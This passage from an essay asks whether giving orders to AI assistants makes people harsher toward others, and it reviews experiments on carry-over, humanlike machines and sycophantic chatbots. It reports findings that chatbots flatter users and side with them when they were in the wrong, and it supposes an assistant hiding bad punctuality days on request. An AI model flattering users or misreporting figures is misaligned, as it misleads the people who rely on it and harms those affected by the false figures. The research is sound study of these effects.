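She would be partly right. Suppose that when she tells it exactly what to do, a good assistant produces a usable rota 98 times in 100 and a mediocre one 94 times. If she starts with no idea which kind she has, one usable rota should raise her estimate that it is the good kind from 50 per cent to only 51, because both kinds nearly always succeed when given exact instructions.

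Ruth's low opinion of the assistant need not harm anyone, but it would if she judged people the same way. Suppose her deputy, Sanjay, drafts next month's rota from her notes and spots that two of the drivers can't work the same shift. If Ruth has got used to thinking that rotas come from her instructions, she may give him no credit for his work. Kipnis's explanation predicts this only if the habit carries over from the assistant to people.

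Shao and colleagues' data suggest that users' sense of command may be weaker than their blunt tone implies. Nearly half of the conversations contained some friction, with failures on both sides. A user who has to explain the same thing three times has less reason to feel that her orders control what happens. But people who rewrite a draft have good reason to credit themselves for the result. Users substantially reworked the chatbot's output in 46 to 60 per cent of conversations, depending on the stakes, and used it unchanged in only 13 to 21 per cent.

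If power over others is what makes people worse, the effect should depend on whether Ruth sees the assistant as someone. Giving it orders shouldn't change her if she regards it as a tool, but if she half believes it has a mind, it should affect her as a forty-first subordinate would. The effect should then be larger with an assistant that has a name and chats than with one that only returns a rota, and larger still in people who think AI systems have feelings.

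If personal control matters, the assistant may do no harm or even some good. Ruth no longer waits for the planners at head office, and she gets home by five. In Cislak's surveys, people with more control over their own lives were slightly less aggressive once the researchers had adjusted for power over others. Ruth may also give the assistant orders she used to give a clerk, and so spend less of her day commanding people. This prediction reverses if the company uses the same system to plan Ruth's day.

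Under Keltner's theory, if the assistant brings Ruth more rewards and removes obstacles, she should feel more powerful and restrain herself less with everyone, whether or not she forms a habit or believes the assistant has a mind. But the assistant doesn't remove the obstacle that matters most in her dealings with drivers, which is that they can still quit, complain or call in sick.

| If this is what changes people | Commanding AI should make Ruth treat people worse | This result would count against it |
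|---|---|---|
| Crediting one's own orders | If the habit carries over to people who work from her instructions | Users give the AI no more credit when they merely ask than when they give orders |
| Power over someone | If she sees the assistant as someone | An assistant she sees as someone has the same effect as plain software |
| Personal control | Only if it leaves her less free | People who gain freedom treat others worse |
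| Feeling powerful | If it makes her feel powerful, whatever she thinks it is | Users feel more powerful but behave as before |

An assistant that shows no distress leads to two opposite predictions about Ruth. She has no suffering to excuse, but if the assistant thanks her for every correction, she also hears no complaints that might restrain her.

### Do habits practised on AI reach people?

Research on computers long concentrated on how people bring the manners they learned with other people to machines. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans*, propose that people now also carry habits from machines back to their dealings with each other, which they call norm leakage. In their account, users stop bothering with courtesy because a chatbot responds helpfully however curtly they address it, and they may then become curt with people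 too.

Their article proposes a hypothesis and reviews other people's experiments. They accept that nobody knows how long such effects last or how large they are outside the laboratory, and that some people may practise patience on a chatbot instead. The 2025 article *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?* is more sceptical and says it is unclear how people's conduct towards AI assistants affects their real-life dealings.

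The most direct evidence for carry-over comes from *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots* (Tey, Mazar and colleagues, 2024). Participants spent two and a half minutes with a partner thinking up a funny caption for a photograph, with a chance of a $25 bonus for the best ones. Some believed their partner was an AI, and others believed it was a person called Alex. Everyone actually worked with GPT-4, which had slightly different instructions to make it sound human when it played Alex. Participants then rated a caption by "Taylor", supposedly another participant, who had written "Im bearly full!"

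People who had worked with an AI rated Taylor's caption lower than people who had worked with "Alex". The difference was 0.24 standard deviations in the first experiment, which recruited 500 people. With a difference of that size, about 59 per cent of the "Alex" group would rate the caption above the AI group's average. The second experiment recruited 761 people, and its main analysis included the 526 who passed a comprehension check. The difference was 0.24 standard deviations when participants thought Taylor would see the rating and 0.21 when they thought only the researchers would.

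Tey and colleagues ruled out two simple explanations. A separate sample of 946 people found the captions from both groups equally funny, so the AI group had not just seen better jokes. Participants in the AI group were also no more likely to suspect that Taylor was a bot.

In the conversations, participants were also more demanding with the supposed AI (a standardised difference of 0.53) and treated it more as an instrument (0.41). They had it write more captions and wrote fewer themselves. But they were no less polite to it, which suggests that curt manners did not carry over. Perhaps they carried over an expectation that others should produce results.

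These experiments don't show that commanding an AI makes people harsher, because nobody assigned participants to command or to cooperate. They all had the same joint task, and those with an AI partner chose to be more demanding. The experiments also had no participants who worked alone, so we can't tell whether dealing with an AI made people harsher or chatting with Alex put them in a kinder mood. Schaerer and colleagues found the same problem in most experiments that compare high power with low power.

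The researchers also found that experience with chatbots did not alter the effect, though they had excluded people with hardly any experience. This finding provides little evidence about whether the effect builds up over years. If years of using AI had made someone a harsh judge, that person would judge Taylor harshly whichever partner they had, so comparing the groups would not reveal the change.

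### Games with bots

Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, measured behavior rather than opinions. Their participants played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate. Both do better if they cooperate than if neither does, but each gains most by refusing while the other cooperates. Everyone played ten rounds against a computer program, which the researchers described to some as a bot and to others as a person. The participants then played ten rounds with a new, human partner.

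People who had played a "bot" cooperated less with the new person. The odds ratio was 0.48 in the first experiment (2,053 participants) and 0.74 in the second (2,118 participants). If someone would have cooperated 60 per cent of the time after playing a supposed human, they would have cooperated about 42 per cent of the time after playing a bot in the first experiment, and about 53 per cent in the second.

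The second figure is the better guide. In the first experiment, people who had played a bot were more likely to suspect that their human partner was also a bot, which could explain some of their reluctance to cooperate. The researchers had also paired participants who had gone through the same treatment, so two wary players could make each other warier. In the second experiment, they paired people regardless of their earlier treatment, and the difference in suspicion disappeared.

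Before the game began in the second experiment, Harrell and Traeger also asked participants how much empathy they felt for their first partner. Those expecting a bot reported less empathy. Adjusting for empathy moved the odds ratio from 0.74 to 0.82, so lower empathy may explain part of the effect.

The program's behaviour mattered as well. If it always cooperated, participants later cooperated more with the new person than if it had chosen at random, with odds ratios of 1.86 and 1.60. This held for bots as much as for supposed humans. In the second experiment, the two effects roughly cancel out:

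0.74 × 1.60 = 1.18

People who had played a bot that always cooperated were afterwards about as cooperative as, or slightly more cooperative than, people who had played a supposed human that chose at random.

Participants took advantage of bots that always cooperated, and did so more than with supposed humans who always cooperated. Yet having had an obliging partner still made them more cooperative with the next person, which counts somewhat against the fear that an always obliging machine will spoil people. But the players were equals, and cooperating in a game isn't the same as obeying an order, so the experiments can't show what command does. They do show that dealing with a machine can affect how people treat someone else shortly afterwards, so any study of commanding AI needs a comparison group that cooperates with AI.

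### Supervisors who blamed a chatbot

One experiment comes closer to Ruth's job. In *How Human is AI?*, Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026) recruited Americans who supervise people at work and had them improve ChatGPT's answers on two tasks. They randomly assigned each supervisor to praise the chatbot, be angry with it, blame it and say it should feel ashamed, or stay neutral. Each supervisor then replied to an email from Jamie, a fictitious subordinate who admitted forgetting an important test before a product went on sale.

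The researchers wanted the supervisors to write these replies themselves, so they hid an instruction in the task, in white text, to use the word "oblivious". They threw out the 19 replies that contained the word, since those supervisors had evidently pasted the task into a chatbot. That left 151 observations.

Two raters who did not know the supervisors' instructions scored the emails from 1 to 5.

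| What the raters scored | After praising ChatGPT | After blaming ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Negative emotion | 1.38 | 2.21 |
| Hostility | 1.21 | 2.08 |
| Disappointment | 1.61 | 2.78 |

If the two groups were equal in size, the difference in negative emotion was about 0.7 standard deviations, much larger than in Tey's experiments. But Bernays and colleagues don't report how either group compared with the neutral one, so blaming a chatbot may have made supervisors harsher, or praising it may have made them kinder.

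The result could also be a demand effect. Participants who had just followed a researcher's orders to tell ChatGPT, over two tasks, to be ashamed of its work may have stayed in that role when Jamie confessed a mistake. Festa's autocratic leaders could also have stayed in role when they filled in their forms, but they did not rate their subordinates lower.

All the supervisors told the chatbot to improve its work, and only their tone differed. So the experiment suggests that how people give orders to AI may matter, but it didn't test whether giving orders matters in itself. The difference is important for most users, since Shao and colleagues found rudeness in fewer than one conversation in a hundred. Ruth's "redo this with two fewer drivers" is closer to the neutral instructions than to the blaming ones.

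### Good manners and children

Carry-over from talking with AI to talking with people need not be bad. Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024), in *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, had people answer customer complaints with help from ChatGPT, which used either empathic or formal language. Each person then discussed the work face to face with another human. In this experiment and a second one with teams, the AI's language carried over into how people spoke to one another, beyond the vocabulary the task supplied. The users picked up the machine's way of speaking, which is a different process from learning to command. The results suggest that a courteous assistant could make a curt user somewhat more courteous.

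Gu and colleagues are particularly concerned about children, who are still learning to take turns and say please. A six-year-old can tell a voice assistant to play the same song repeatedly without annoying it, while a brother might object. The researchers present the harm as a possibility and call for evidence about development. But a child who learns early that the assistant isn't a person may also learn to treat it differently from people.

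Researchers could test this by randomly giving some families a voice assistant that answers only when the child says "please", and others one that answers any command. After several months, teachers who didn't know which kind each child had at home would record how the child asked classmates for things. Researchers could include a third group without a voice assistant to tell whether the first kind had improved manners or the second had damaged them.

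### Would a more humanlike AI help?

If people feel less empathy for a bot and then treat the next person worse, making the bot seem more human might help. Harrell and Traeger suggest that more humanlike robots might encourage empathy and cooperation, but the experiments in Kim and McGill's *AI-induced dehumanization* (2024) give a reason to be careful.

In one study, 195 people watched a video of the same robot either dancing or doing parkour. Those who watched it dance saw more of a mind in it. All the participants then considered proposals such as replacing factory workers' meals with shakes, housing them in tiny capsule rooms and tracking their movements with wristbands. Support for these proposals averaged 3.04 out of 7 among those who had watched the dancing and 2.64 among those who had watched the parkour, a difference of 0.38 standard deviations.

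Kim and McGill explain this by assimilation. When a machine seems to have feelings, people place it closer to humans. They still think it has much less of a mind than a person, so grouping it with humans lowers their idea of what a person is. In an experiment with 280 people, some read that AI can respond to emotions with empathy and others read that it can't really feel. Participants then placed AI and an ordinary person on a scale from 0 (an object with no intelligence) to 100 (a fully developed human).

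| Who or what they rated | After reading that AI is emotionally capable | After reading that it is not |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 41 | 27 |
| An ordinary person | 78 | 83 |

After reading about harsh conditions in Amazon's warehouses, the same participants chose between an Amazon and a Costco gift card as their prize if they won a draw. Among those who had read about emotionally capable AI, 65 per cent chose Amazon, compared with 52 per cent of the others. In another experiment, 331 people read about a customer-service virtual assistant and could donate a 25-cent bonus to support human staff's mental health. About 37 per cent donated if the assistant was good with emotions, compared with 50 per cent if it was not.

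The article that played down AI's abilities also told readers that machines lack human intuition and empathy, so it may have raised their opinion of people instead of the other article lowering it. In another experiment, 651 people read about an AI therapist, an AI that made medical diagnoses or, as a more neutral comparison, a program that summarised questionnaires. Those who read about the therapist dehumanised people more (3.12 out of 7) than those who read about the summariser (2.86). The diagnostic AI made no significant difference (2.92) even though participants thought it highly capable, so intelligence alone did not lower their view of people.

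These differences are small, and in the experiments on gift cards and donations they passed the usual threshold for statistical significance by a small margin. Participants only watched or read about machines, so if the effect is real, it doesn't depend on giving commands. It would affect people who see a friendly robot in an advertisement as well as people who give one orders.

This complicates the advice to make AI more humanlike, because doing so could improve how people treat the machine but worsen how they treat each other. Greater empathy for the machine might reduce one kind of carry-over, but assimilation lowers people's view of humans. And if power over others is what corrupts, a more humanlike assistant would also make Ruth's orders more like orders to a person.

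Kim and McGill found a possible remedy. In an experiment with 451 people, they told some participants that the robot could also see infrared, ultraviolet and X-rays. Among these participants, the dancing robot reduced dehumanisation from 3.16 to 2.83, whereas the ordinary dancing robot increased it from 2.99 to 3.32. Apparently, a machine with both feelings and X-ray vision seems too different from us to count as a kind of person, so people seem more human by contrast. LSE's *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse* (2025), a summary of the research, advises companies to stress how AI differs from humans and to remind customers when they are dealing with a person. This advice is sensible but goes beyond the evidence, because a line of text saying "you are now talking to a human" marks the difference much less strongly than X-ray vision does.

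Gu and colleagues similarly recommend chatbots that stay respectful without flattering, object calmly to demeaning orders and make clear that they are machines. They acknowledge that someone would have to test whether this design improved users' conduct.

### Flattery, unfair treatment and delegation

AI could make people behave worse in ways unrelated to giving orders, of which flattery is the best studied. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. The models also sided with the user in 51 per cent of a set of disputes in which members of an online forum had judged the user to be in the wrong.

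The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the last, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those with a flattering chatbot were afterwards about 25 per cent more convinced that they were in the right, and about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

Command can't explain this difference, because people in both groups used a chatbot in the same way. In another of the experiments, with 801 people, believing the reply came from an AI rather than a human made no significant difference. The content of the advice changed their minds, and a flattering friend would presumably have had the same effect.

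The comparison may also overstate the effect of flattery. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, includes the other chatbot's instructions, which were to take the view that the user's actions were unreasonable and morally unacceptable. So the live experiment seems to have compared flattery with polite criticism, and some of the difference may come from criticism making people more willing to apologise.

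*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a flattering chatbot with a neutral one in a preregistered experiment with 1,099 people. One conversation with the flattering chatbot did not make people blame the other person in a conflict more or consider that person's perspective less. This doesn't contradict Cheng's result, since people can feel more in the right without blaming anyone else more, but it suggests the harm is narrower than that result implies.

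Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. They randomly assigned each person to no chatbot or to a flattering, neutral or challenging one, to talk to about personal matters every other day. At the end, people with the flattering chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real social contacts than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations). They did not spend less time with others. They also did not rate themselves more favourably than the average person, as people might if power had inflated their view of themselves.

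Leaders seldom hear disagreement, and a flattering chatbot gives the same experience to people who command nobody. If some of the apparent effects of power come from rarely hearing disagreement, chatbots could produce them in many more people than promotions do.

An AI's power over people can also change how they treat others. SDA Bocconi, a business school in Milan, summarises experiments in which people received an unfair decision from either an AI or a human. Those treated unfairly by an AI were less likely to punish another person's unfairness later. The researchers think people blame an AI less and so become less sensitive to injustice. The participants received the decisions rather than making them, so this can't be a metamorphic effect of power.

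Delegation could also make people act less honestly by making cheating easier. Suppose Ruth tells the assistant to make last month's punctuality figures look as good as possible, and it leaves out the three worst days. She may be more willing to do this than to delete the days herself, since she never has to type a false number. Even if she did it every month, her opinion of her drivers need not have changed. She would only have found an easier way to cheat, much as some of the leaders in Bendahan's and Giurge's experiments took more when they got a more profitable option. To find out whether delegation had changed her, researchers would have to test whether she also cheated more afterwards when she filled in the figures on her own.

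### The missing experiment

To separate these explanations, an experiment could assign people either to command a partner or to work with it as an equal, and vary whether they believed the partner was a person or a machine. It would last for months and then measure how participants treated someone else. Among existing studies, Tey's and Harrell's varied what people believed about their partner, Bernays's varied the tone of people's orders, and Ibrahim's lasted for weeks, but none varied whether people were in command.

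Suppose participants produce a weekly newsletter with a partner for six months. Some are in command and set the partner's tasks, accept or reject the work and decide whether the partner stays on the project. The others share every decision with a partner who can also reject their work. The same language model writes every partner's contributions, so nobody has a better partner.

Pretending for six months that a model is a person would be hard to justify. It would also be hard to sustain, since some of MacLellan's participants grew suspicious within an hour. It would be better to hire real people as the human partners and have them pass on the model's drafts. These partners would have to agree beforehand to take orders, and the researchers would have to protect them from abuse.

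At the start, each month and at the end, every participant would rate a report by a new colleague and divide some dull work with that colleague. The colleague would know nothing about the participant's group. The table shows the average final ratings we might expect under each of the main explanations, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| What changes people | Commanded a human | Worked with a human as an equal | Commanded a machine | Worked with a machine as an equal |
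|---|---|---|---|---|
| The habit of command | 5.2 | 5.5 | 5.2 | 5.5 |
| Power over someone | 5.2 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Dealing with machines | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| None of these | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

The first two rows differ only for people who commanded a machine, the group whose results matter most for Ruth. Adding a group that did the same work alone with ordinary software would let the researchers tell whether the others had become harsher or kinder. The researchers should also ask participants how much control they felt over their own working day. If commanding a machine gave people more freedom, and freedom made them kinder, a gain of 0.3 from the freedom could hide a loss of 0.3 from commanding.

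Telling the first two rows apart means detecting an interaction. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, a difference of 0.3 points is 0.2 standard deviations, and detecting it would again take about 3,200 people. Having participants rate a colleague at the start as well as the end would reduce that number. If the two ratings correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the first removes about half of the unexplained variation (1 − 0.7² = 0.51), so about 1,600 people would be enough. If one in five dropped out, the researchers would have to recruit 2,000. A study of that size would be expensive but not unreasonable, given that Ibrahim and colleagues studied 1,364 people for three weeks.

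Most recruits would also use AI at home or at work, which would shrink any difference between the groups. The researchers could ask them to record this use, but could hardly ask them to stop for half a year.

Finally, participants should rate one more colleague a few weeks after the newsletter has ended. Tey and colleagues measured carry-over within minutes and suggested that a cooling-off period might remove it. If the people who commanded a machine were harsh on the last day but not a few weeks later, Ruth might only need a short break between instructing the assistant and reading Sanjay's rota.
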